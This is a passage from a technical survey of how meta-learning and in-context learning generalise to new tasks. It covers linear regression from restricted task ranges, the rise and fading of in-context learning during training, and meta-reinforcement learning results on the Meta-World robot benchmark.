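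These theories describe the limit of very large dimensions. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves linear attention at finite size, including the whole course of training. In ten dimensions, training on ten sequences brought the training loss close to zero and raised the error on new sequences, while training on 100 sequences lowered that error. Bai and Huang call the number of sequences task diversity, but each sequence has its own task vector, so adding sequences adds both data and tasks. The difference they calculate between the loss on the training sequences and the error on new ones is therefore the sum of the datapoint gap and the task gap, and their results cannot show how much each contributes.

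## Linear regression from a restricted range of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues limited the number of training tasks but drew them from the whole task space. A training set can also contain millions of tasks that are all alike. Goddard and colleagues studied this case by drawing an unlimited number of tasks from only part of the task space.

### Vectors from a spherical cap

Each task is again a vector $w$ that gives an input $x$ the label $w \cdot x$, now in ten dimensions. All the vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The researchers drew training vectors uniformly from a cap of this sphere, which contains every vector within a chosen angle (the half-angle) of a fixed pole. A half-angle of 15° gives a small cap of similar tasks, 90° gives half the sphere, and 180° gives all of it. The researchers trained one transformer for each half-angle from 15° to 180°, in steps of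 15°. Every training sequence used a new vector, so each transformer trained on about 7.4 million tasks.

The tests used new vectors drawn from bands five degrees wide at various angles from the pole. The network received 49 input–label pairs and predicted the label of a fiftieth input. Vectors from bands inside the cap give novel tasks from the training distribution, while those from outside it give tasks that training could never have produced.

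Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap, but their error rose outside it. For caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly equal in every band, even at the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest training task for a 120° cap. With label noise of variance 0.25, this transition occurred at about 135°.

Goddard and colleagues located the change by dividing the standard deviation of a network's error across the bands by its mean error. This ratio should be small for a general method of linear regression, which works equally well in every direction. It fell sharply at the transition, so the exact cut-off for the ratio makes little difference.

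### Why the ideal estimator stays inside the cap

For tasks from the cap, the best estimate is an average of all the cap's vectors, weighted by how well each explains the support examples:

$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\; p(w) \prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw}$$

Here $p(w)$ is constant on the cap and zero elsewhere. The estimator is the same as the known-tasks estimator, except that it averages over a continuous range of vectors instead of a list. A vector outside the cap gets no weight, however well it fits the examples. Because the cap is curved, the average lies slightly beneath its surface, but it still cannot equal a vector outside the cap.

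Suppose a cap in two dimensions contains every unit vector within 60° of (1, 0), and the true task is (0, 1), at 90°. As the number of examples grows, the estimate approaches the nearest vector in the cap, (0.5, 0.87), which has a squared error of 0.27. Further examples do not reduce this error. Least squares, by contrast, recovers (0, 1) exactly from two noise-free examples.

The squared error between two unit vectors at an angle $\beta$ is $2 - 2\cos\beta$, which is at most 4. The table uses this formula for a task 175° from the pole in ten dimensions.

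| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere's surface | Error of the nearest vector in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | under 0.0001% | 3.88 |
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 |

The transformer trained on the 120° cap had a low error at a distance where the ideal estimator's error would be about 0.85. Even networks trained on 45° caps did somewhat better than the ideal estimator at this distance. The networks had evidently not learned the best solution for their training tasks, and neither did those of Raventós and colleagues when trained on enough tasks. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior over tasks would produce this behaviour.

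The result is a little less striking given how much of the sphere the caps cover. Most of a ten-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap omits only 6% of the possible tasks, although some of those are far from any training task. Training on a 90° cap, which covers half the tasks, was not enough for generalisation to the rest.

Specialising helps when examples are few. With five noise-free examples in ten dimensions, many vectors fit perfectly, and choosing the shortest gives an average squared error of 0.5. For a 15° cap, guessing the pole gives an error of at most 0.07 with no examples. The specialised transformers accordingly beat least squares on short contexts inside their caps. Least squares is exact after ten noise-free examples, and it beat the 15° network on long contexts.

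Networks trained on narrow caps also went through a cruder solution early in training. On a 45° cap, the network at first used only each input's component along the pole, and later learned to use the other directions too.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for both kinds of solution inside one network. They trained small transformers on linear regression, dice rolls and Markov chains, and examined the hidden states, the vectors a network computes between its layers. On training tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of fixed directions, one for each task, with weights that approximated each task's probability given the examples. The same kind of averaging keeps the ideal estimator inside the cap. On new tasks, the networks relied on other directions, nearly at right angles to the training-task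 directions, which emerged only when there were enough training tasks.

Yan and colleagues call a task out-of-distribution if it is missing from a finite list of training tasks, even if it comes from the same source as the tasks on the list. Their result therefore concerns the number of training tasks more than their spread.

### Varying number and spread together

Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the error on novel tasks inside the training range and $E_{\text{out}}$ the error on tasks outside it. The task gap for tasks outside the range then has two parts:

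$$E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{fresh}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{fresh}})}_{\text{limited number}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}})}_{\text{limited range}}$$

Goddard and colleagues measured $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ on a grid of 480 models. They combined the 12 half-angles with ten numbers of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and trained four models for each combination. The test inside the range used vectors within five degrees of the pole, and the test outside it used vectors within five degrees of the opposite pole. Three regimes appeared:

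| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few, especially for a wide cap | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The effect of the number of training tasks depends on how widely they are spread. When a few tasks are scattered over a wide cap, the gaps between them are large, and the network fits its training data without learning to solve new tasks, even inside the cap. With millions of tasks from a narrow cap, the network learns to solve new tasks inside the cap but not elsewhere.

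The boundaries depend on the definition of success. Goddard and colleagues required an error below 1% of the largest possible error within the cap, and that maximum is smaller for a narrow cap because its vectors are similar. A model trained on a 15° cap therefore had to reach a squared error of about 0.003 inside its cap, while a model trained on a cap of 90° or more needed only 0.04. Without this correction, a model trained on a narrow cap would appear to do well there even if it guessed an arbitrary vector from the cap.

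Success on the test tasks near the pole requires more than recalling a nearby training task. Training tasks surround the test tasks, but hardly any are close to them, because almost all of a cap's surface in ten dimensions lies near its edge. Even in the 15° cap, only about one vector in 20,000 falls within five degrees of the pole.

The researchers also repeated the test of Raventós and colleagues on the path between two training vectors. With enough training tasks, the transformers outperformed the known-tasks estimator at every half-angle, including the narrow ones. A network can therefore stop relying on individual stored tasks and still generalise only within the range those tasks came from.

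An evaluation that holds out training tasks at random measures $E_{\text{in}}$, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned linear regression in general from one that has learned it only for a narrow cap. Distinguishing them requires holding out a whole region of the task space, as tieredImageNet does by reserving entire categories of classes for testing.

### Dimension, depth and nonlinear tasks

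The threshold in the number of tasks rose with the dimension in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but the threshold in spread stayed near 120° even in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere instead of 94%. The share of tasks covered therefore cannot set the threshold. Networks with two, three and ten layers also all changed behaviour at about the same angle.

Networks trained on caps with half-angles of about 45° or more also succeeded on shorter task vectors from the same range of directions, although every training vector had length 1.

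In a classification version, the label shows only whether $w \cdot x$ is positive. The change then came at about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear network as the task, with labels

$$y = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In three dimensions, such a task has 12 parameters. When they drew all 12 from one sphere, the change came at about 60°. When they drew $W_1$ and $w_2$ from separate spheres, it came at about 135°.

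The same family of functions therefore has different thresholds depending on how one describes it. In the single-sphere version, $w_2$ is small near both poles, so tasks at opposite ends of the sphere resemble each other. This makes the angle between two parameter vectors a poor measure of how different the tasks are.

### Tasks from low-dimensional subspaces

Goddard and colleagues give no theory that predicts the 120° threshold. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, considered the caps intractable, so they analysed a simpler restriction. Their training vectors come from two or more subspaces, such as two planes through the origin. Each sequence uses a normally distributed vector from one randomly chosen subspace. The sum of a vector from each plane usually lies in neither plane, so training produces it with probability zero, but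 it lies in the planes' span, the set of all such sums.

The theorems concern a single layer of linear attention with the best possible weights for the training distribution. As the prompts become very long, first in training and then in testing, the error on tasks in the span falls to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, even where no training task could lie. If the test tasks come instead from a $q$-dimensional subspace tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, where $q$ is the span's dimension, the error is

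$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

The result for more than two subspaces also assumes that they are at right angles to one another and equally likely.

The optimal weights explain both results. Let $s$ be the average squared size of the training vectors along one of their principal directions, let $M$ be the total of these averages plus the noise variance, and let $n$ be the number of examples in a training prompt. The network multiplies its estimate of the task vector along that direction by

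$$a = \frac{n s}{(n+1)s + M}$$

With long prompts, $a$ approaches 1 in every direction where the training vectors vary at all and is 0 in the others. The network therefore loses the part of a new vector that lies outside the span of the training vectors, as it does when there are fewer training tasks than dimensions. For a vector tilted 30° out of the span, that part accounts for a quarter of the squared length.

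The formula also shows that linear attention cannot specialise in the two planes. Its weights depend only on averages such as $s$, and a single cloud of vectors filling the whole span can have the same averages as two separate planes.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem here because a full transformer could specialise to the training tasks. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. With long prompts, its error approached zero on test subspaces at every angle between the two. The ideal estimator for the training tasks would instead project a vector halfway between them onto one subspace, losing about half of the vector's squared length. Outside the span of the two subspaces, the model's error levelled off at the value given by the theorem.

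They found the same pattern with curves. After training on sequences that each used a multiple of one of three cosine curves, the model could learn combinations of all three. When it was trained on multiples of only one curve, its error rose as the test function moved away from that curve. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) had reported the same difference between training on one subspace and training on several for linear tasks.

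The span of the training tasks does not explain the threshold for caps, although Kwon and colleagues offer it as an explanation for earlier successes outside the training distribution. Even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so it spans the whole space, and linear attention trained on it should succeed everywhere if prompts are long enough. The transformers trained on caps well below 120° did not, presumably because, unlike linear attention, they can learn a rule specific to the cap.

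The limit at the edge of the span also depends on the theorem's assumption that the training vectors have no component outside the span. If they have even a small one, $s$ is above zero there, and a long enough prompt brings $a$ close to 1, though the prompt can need to be very long. With $M = 10$ and $s = 0.001$, $a$ reaches one half only at about 10,000 examples.

With finite data, it therefore matters how much the training tasks vary in each direction, as well as which directions they span. The mismatch term of Letey and colleagues reflects this. If the training tasks vary equally in all directions, the test tasks' directions make no difference.

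Kwon and colleagues also analysed how the spread of training tasks affects training speed. When the tasks come from two subspaces that share some directions, linear attention learns the shared directions first and the others soon afterwards. By their approximate calculation, this shortens the slow initial phase by at most about 17% compared with drawing every task from one subspace with the same span.

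### How far results on linear tasks carry

Linear tasks are an unusually favourable case because least squares solves all of them. A network that learns this rule from tasks inside a cap can use it unchanged on tasks outside. When the new tasks need a different rule, the evidence is much less encouraging.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and small ReLU networks, then tested each model on the other two kinds of function. Given enough examples of a new function, each model's predictions were close to those from fitting a function of the kind it was trained on to those examples. For example, the model trained on linear functions made predictions on the quadratic data similar to those of a linear fit.

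The shape of the error curve supports this reading. In 20 dimensions, when the models trained on linear and quadratic functions were tested on a new kind of function, their error peaked at exactly 20 examples. Ordinary linear regression has a similar peak when the number of examples equals the number of unknown weights. Adding more training tasks of the same kind did not help, which fits the cap experiments, where more tasks could not make up for a narrow range.

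Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, examples of a random linear rule that assigned each word one of ten labels. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance. A GPT-2 model trained on this task did well, so the task was learnable. Far stronger language models have appeared since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Other changes can make a network fail even when the rule stays linear. Goddard and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on task vectors orthogonal to all those in training. The subspace theory predicts this, because such vectors lie outside the span of the training vectors. The range of the inputs matters too. When Goddard and colleagues drew the inputs from a cap and the task vectors from the whole sphere, they found a noisier transition at about 105°.

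Most real tasks have no known measure of similarity as natural as the angle between two vectors, so the 120° threshold does not translate into a rule for choosing training tasks. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) argues that extrapolating to arbitrary unseen tasks is ill-posed and becomes feasible only when tasks share some structure. Its method expresses a new task as a familiar task plus a transformation that also occurs among the training tasks, so that only the combination is new, as with a sum of vectors from two training planes.

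## Ability on new tasks that appears in training and then fades

A transformer can learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability, even while its training loss keeps falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect with handwritten characters.

### Copying a label or recalling it

Each training sequence contained eight Omniglot drawings with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and another three all showed one different character, so picking the most common label would not work. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find the matching drawings in the sequence and copy their label, or retrieve the label from its weights.

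The researchers tested each method separately. In the copying test, a sequence had four drawings of each of two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so remembering training labels did not help and chance accuracy was 50%. In the recall test, characters kept their training labels, but none of the eight examples showed the query's character. The copying test is only a limited measure of performance on novel tasks, because only the labelling is new.

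Earlier research with the same set-up stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the copying test peaked. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then fell until the ability was gone, while accuracy on the recall test slowly increased. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall when they trained MAML with fixed labels.

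The decline is surprising because copying can solve every training sequence. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying is never quite exact because attention always gives a little weight to the wrong examples, and that recall can remove the small loss this leaves.

Training on more characters helped networks keep the ability for longer, but adding layers did not reliably do so. With 256,000 drawings in total, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak and the decline. When the imbalance was extreme, the network never learned to copy.

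A penalty on large weights stopped the decline, at least for the length of training, but the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. The penalty worked when the researchers applied it only to the image encoder or only to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and which other research has identified as a store of facts. It did not work on the attention layers alone. The penalty probably works by discouraging the networks from storing labels, much as meta-regularisation did for canonical poses.

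### The closest approach to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues found a similar turning point in linear regression. When a small transformer was trained on few tasks, its predictions first moved towards those of ridge regression, the best rule for new tasks, and then away from them, towards those of the known-tasks estimator.

For up to $2^{10}$ training tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge was roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so 16 times as many tasks delayed this step by a factor of only 3.7. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the network kept approaching ridge until training ended, even in runs four times as long. The researchers take this as evidence that networks learn differently when there are many tasks, rather than just taking longer to memorise them. They also acknowledge that the runs were finite and that the learning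 rate was falling.

### Urns, regression and classification

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, tests for the same change in three settings. Each setting has a memorising predictor, which is optimal for the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which is optimal for the distribution those tasks are drawn from.

| Setting | One training task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
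|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | An urn with fixed proportions of 8 to 16 types of ball | Averages the known urns, weighted by how well each explains the balls drawn so far | Adds one to the count of each type and uses the resulting proportions |
| Linear regression | A task vector | Known-tasks estimator | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Compares the query with all the stored items and ignores the examples | Compares the query with the examples and favours the labels of the most similar ones |

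In classification, the examples are noisy copies of items, and the query is another noisy copy of one of them. This closely resembles the choice between copying and recall with Omniglot.

Suppose one of the two training urns contains 90% red balls and the other 10%, with the rest blue, and a new urn has given six red balls and four blue ones. These draws are 81 times as likely from the first training urn as from the second, so the memorising predictor gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it $(6+1)/(10+2)$, or 58%. As in regression, more evidence does not correct the memorising predictor, which still gives 90% after 60 red balls in 100 draws.

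To measure which predictor a network $h$ resembles, the researchers compared its outputs with those of both. With $d$ as the distance between two sets of predictions, the relative distance is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, \text{gen}) - d(h, \text{mem})}{d(\text{gen}, \text{mem})}\right)$$

This is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor, 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor, and 0.5 for one equally far from both. If distance is measured as the plain difference in probability, a network that answered 70% in the urn example would score 0.38.

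The researchers trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, for 100,000 steps in the main experiments. Results were similar in all three settings. Networks trained on few tasks soon memorised them, while those trained on many usually still generalised when training ended. Networks trained on a moderate number came close to the generalising predictor, then moved to the memorising one and got worse at new tasks. In classification, this rise and fall often occurred with only one or two of the task counts tested.

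### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the order of events by asking how a learner following Bayes' rule would divide its belief between the two predictors. They assume that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions and that training has diminishing returns.

The initial belief in a predictor depends on its complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. In the urn and regression settings, the memorising predictor's file has to include a list of all the training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks. The generalising predictor doesn't need this list, so the initial belief in it is higher.

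Each training sequence then shifts belief towards whichever predictor fits it better. On training tasks this is nearly always the memorising predictor, because its average loss $L_{\text{mem}}$ is below the generalising predictor's $L_{\text{gen}}$. The evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps $t$ if the network used every sequence fully. With diminishing returns, it grows as $t^{1-\alpha}$. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is then

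$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\underbrace{(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}})}_{\Delta L} \;-\; \underbrace{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}_{\Delta K}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence. The memorising predictor gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and the generalising predictor gets the remaining weight. The weighted average of their answers is the forecast of the network's output.

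With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta K = 20$, the value of $\eta$ is −10 after 10,000 steps, and the memorising predictor has a weight of less than one in 20,000. The two weights are equal after 40,000 steps. After 90,000 steps $\eta$ is +10, and the generalising predictor has almost no weight left. The weight shifts because the complexity penalty stays the same while the evidence grows and eventually outweighs it.

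### How well the account fits

The formula has three adjustable constants. For each combination of setting, context length, dimension and network width, the researchers fitted these constants to 80% of the pairings of training time and number of tasks and held out the other 20% for testing. Across 72 such combinations, the formula's predictions had a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification.

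That is a very good fit for three constants, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out pairings came from the same grid as the fitted ones, and the sequences came from the training tasks, so the forecasts did not include outputs on new tasks. The account also does not cover the earliest part of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

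Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted value of $\beta$ fell as width increased. In the account, this means that the penalty on complexity is weaker for larger networks. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that enlarging a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed.

### When decline begins and when memorising takes over

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which the network switches from one predictor to the other:

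$$t_{\text{switch}} = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. It lengthens the list that the memorising predictor needs, which raises $\Delta K$, and it makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers $\Delta L$. The exponent magnifies both effects because it is greater than 1. If doubling the tasks in the made-up example raised $\Delta K$ from 20 to 30 and lowered $\gamma\,\Delta L$ from 0.1 to 0.075, the switch would move from 40,000 steps to 160,000.

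Wurgaft and colleagues tested this prediction with urns, using up to 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. The switching time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but in the two latest switches the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted. The researchers gradually lowered the learning rate here because, at a constant rate, the networks tended to stall before they fully matched the memorising predictor. In regression, lowering the rate helped with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

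Growth faster than $M$ can be consistent with the exponent of 0.47 because the two results concern different events. Raventós and colleagues recorded when a network was closest to ridge, which is when its decline began. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded when a network was equally far from both predictors, which comes later. If both patterns held in the same setting, four times as many tasks would delay the start of the decline by a factor of about 1.9 and the switch by a factor of more than four, so the decline would last longer. Nobody has shown that both hold in one setting, since one result comes from regression and the other from urns.

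The formula for $\eta$ does not predict when the decline starts, because the weight on memorising rises from the first step. A network probably gets closer to ridge at first because it is still learning to do regression at all, then moves away from it once the growing weight on memorising has more effect than that improvement.

The two groups disagree about what happens when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that the networks kept approaching ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks also approach the memorising predictor, and do so faster, so the relative distance keeps rising. Both findings can be true. Suppose the predictors are 0.25 apart, and a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The network is now closer to ridge, but its relative distance has risen from 0.1 to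 0.3. Wurgaft and colleagues think it likely that every such network would eventually turn away from ridge, but their regression runs were too short to show this.

### Competing circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain the decline by the parts of the network that carry out each method. They trained a network on Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised them without first learning the best general rule, which estimates from the sequence how often each symbol follows another. With more chains, it learned that rule and later memorised the chains. The time between the two grew as the inverse square of the difference between the number of chains and an upper limit, which they estimate at about 7,000. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would quadruple that time. Beyond the limit, they expect the general rule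 to last indefinitely because the network cannot encode that many chains.

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between learning the general circuit and memorising. When they slowed the learning of one part of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. I think the slowing experiment is a problem for an account based only on loss and complexity, since it changed neither the loss nor the complexity of either solution. Adjusting the account's fitted constants could reproduce the higher threshold but would not explain it.

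*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods also help each other. A two-layer transformer was trained on sequences with only two labelled drawings before the query. After copying had faded, the network still did not rely purely on recall. It needed the correct label to appear in the sequence, even if it was attached to the wrong drawing. The network chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the label was present, but barely more often than chance when it was absent.

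This hybrid method uses almost the same second layer as copying. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, and any that had been copying still copied. The change was in the first layer, where attention moved from the previous item to the current one. As the hybrid method slowly develops, it apparently helps copying to emerge by building a layer that both use.

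Copying persisted when the query was identical to one of the example drawings rather than a different drawing of the same character. This supports the 2023 suggestion that copying fades because the query and the example don't match exactly.

### Memorising as a refinement of the general rule

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general rule is approximately a simplified version of the memorising rule, and that a network reaches it on the way to the memorising rule. On their account, the rise and fall of ability on new tasks need not involve competition between circuits.

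The two training lines with slopes 1 and −1 illustrate the idea. For them, the known-tasks estimator can be written as

$$\hat w_{\text{known}} = \tanh(u) = u - \frac{u^3}{3} + \dots, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j x_j y_j$$

The full function cannot exceed 1, so it failed on the line with slope 2. The first term alone has no such limit. It is proportional to $\sum_j x_j y_j$, which on average grows in proportion to the true slope, so with suitable scaling it also works for new lines. A learner that learns the simple terms before the complicated ones will therefore generalise before it memorises.

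Turnbull and Simon worked this out for kernel regression, which combines fixed features of the input and has no circuits to learn. The simple terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while memorising depends on finer statistics, such as how heavy-tailed their distribution is. In three dimensions, they chose four training tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these tasks and had not memorised them after a billion samples.

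They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 regression tasks and varied only the statistics of the task vectors. With ordinary random tasks, the network came close to ridge regression and then memorised. When they reduced the task vectors' fourth-order departure from a normal distribution to 30% of its original size, memorising started later. When they removed the departure, the network kept generalising for the whole run.

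The number of tasks was the same each time, so the length of the list to be stored cannot alone determine the timing. This result challenges the complexity account more strongly than the kernel results do, because it comes from the same kind of network. So far it has been shown only for linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping keeps the version of a network from before the decline, but it requires validation data from tasks kept out of training. Fresh examples from the training tasks will not reveal the decline. As a network approaches the memorising predictor, it approaches the best possible performance on those tasks, so $E_{\text{fresh}}$ falls while $E_{\text{novel}}$ rises. In regression there is also practically no datapoint gap to reveal the decline. Singh and colleagues add that the loss of ability is gradual, so developers who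 don't test for it may not notice.

Stopping early also leaves the network less accurate on its training tasks. If the model will only be used on those tasks, the later version is better.

A network that has trained too long may still retain some of the ability it appears to have lost on new tasks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained small transformers on linear regression until they had memorised their tasks. They measured which directions in weight space affected the outputs most across the data. Directions that serve many examples should rank above those that store one particular task. Keeping only the high-ranking directions in a feed-forward layer closed about half the gap to the best early-stopped performance on held-out tasks, but worsened performance on the training tasks. Doing the same to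 an attention layer worsened performance on both.

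## Robot manipulation with new goals and new skills

All the learners so far were given their support sets, but in meta-reinforcement learning the agent has to collect its own. Each task is an environment with its own reward, and the support set is a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed during its first attempts, called episodes. An agent that explores badly therefore gets a poor support set, even if it could have learned well from a better one.

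Meta-training looks for shared weights $\theta$ that collect the most reward over the first $k$ episodes of a task $T$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{k}\sum_{t} r_{e,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{e,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $e$. Because later episodes count too, the agent can benefit from using an early one to find out what the task is. Some evaluations instead give the agent $k$ practice episodes and score only the next one, as Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

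MAML needs little change for this setting because its inner loop simply takes gradient steps on the episodes the agent has collected. The other standard method, RL², feeds the whole history of states, actions and rewards to a network with memory. The network adapts without changing its weights, so RL² is a form of in-context learning.

### New positions and new skills in Meta-World

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 skills for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pressing a button or putting an object on a shelf. Each skill comes with many positions for the object and the goal. The benchmark has three main versions for meta-learning:

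| Version | Meta-training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One skill in 50 arrangements of object and goal | The same skill in new arrangements |
| ML10 | 10 skills | 5 other skills |
| ML45 | 45 skills | 5 other skills |

If a task is a skill with one particular goal, all three versions test on novel tasks. These come from the same source as the training tasks in ML1, and from outside it in ML10 and ML45. To measure how much the success rate drops on new skills, it is more convenient to treat each skill as a task and its arrangements as datapoints. The task gap is then the success rate on training skills in new arrangements minus the success rate on held-out skills.

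Agents no longer have much trouble with new goals for a familiar skill, but new skills are much harder for them. Grigsby and colleagues' agent, MetaBFM, became almost perfect on six ML1 skills with new goals.

### Why the goal is hidden

At every step the agent receives 39 numbers. They give the positions of the gripper and up to two objects, now and one step earlier, and three of them are reserved for the goal's coordinates. The meta-learning versions normally set these three to zero. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* explains that this forces the agent to find the goal by trial and error.

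If the goal's coordinates were visible, a single fixed policy could move straight to each goal without using its earlier episodes. This is the memorisation that Yin and colleagues described. Hiding the goal makes the tasks within a skill mutually exclusive, because the same starting scene then requires different movements in different tasks.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right and stays there for ten episodes. An agent without memory that always goes left succeeds half the time on average. An agent with memory can try the left first and switch if it fails, so it succeeds in half of its first episodes and all of the later ones, an average of 95%. If the agents could see the goal, both could reach 100%, and the test would no longer distinguish them.

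Even when the goal is hidden, an agent could recognise a training skill at once, because the objects in the scene differ between skills and the numbers for a second object are zero when there is only one. It could then recall a stored routine for that skill and use its episodes only to find the goal. This would be learner overfitting, and it would fail on a skill for which the agent has no routine.

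### Success on training skills and on held-out skills

When the benchmark appeared in 2019, its designers tested seven algorithms on it. Agents could learn one skill at a time reasonably well, but the algorithms struggled to learn even ten at once.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran MAML and RL² in *Meta-World+*, with ten random seeds each. The agents had ten episodes to adapt to a held-out skill, then three test episodes for each goal position. Both methods had only modest success, with no statistical difference between them under the current reward functions. The published curves cover only held-out skills, so they do not show the gap in performance between training and held-out skills.

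Two other papers report results for both new goals and new skills. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tested MAML. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested its own method, DAMI, which learns by imitation and then fine-tunes on a few examples of each new skill. DAMI therefore doesn't have to explore, so its results can't be fairly compared with those of the reinforcement learners.

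| Method | Benchmark | Training skills | Held-out skills | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | ML10 | 21.0% | 13.2% | 7.8 points |
| DAMI | ML10 | 87.23% | 56.80% | 30.4 points |
| DAMI | ML45 | 79.05% | 37.53% | 41.5 points |

MAML has by far the smallest gap, but only because its training success was so low. It succeeded in about 21% of attempts on the skills it had trained on, so its gap could not have exceeded 21 points. On ML10, MAML's success rate on new skills was 63% of its rate on training skills, and DAMI's was 65%, so the two methods did about equally well by this measure.

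The training skills are not too hard to learn. McLean and colleagues report that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on one skill at a time, reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50. Three agents that learned ten skills together, and were given both the goal and a code identifying the skill, succeeded 74% to 85% of the time. MAML's 21% therefore mostly reflects a failure to learn its training skills under meta-learning conditions. An agent's score on new skills gives little information about generalisation until the agent has mastered its training skills.

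*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a more recent agent, with over 50% success on the held-out skills of ML10 and ML45. METTA's memory is a small network that takes a gradient step after every action, and it also keeps a summary of each finished episode. It falls between MAML, which adapts by changing its weights, and RL², which changes only its memory. Najar and colleagues also test new arrangements of the training skills separately from the held-out skills, which is necessary to measure the task gap properly.

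However, they left the goal coordinates visible in ML10 and ML45, so their agent has to work out what kind of skill a new task needs, but not where the goal is. The result is good evidence of transfer between skills, but it should not be ranked with results from hidden-goal experiments.

### An average over five skills

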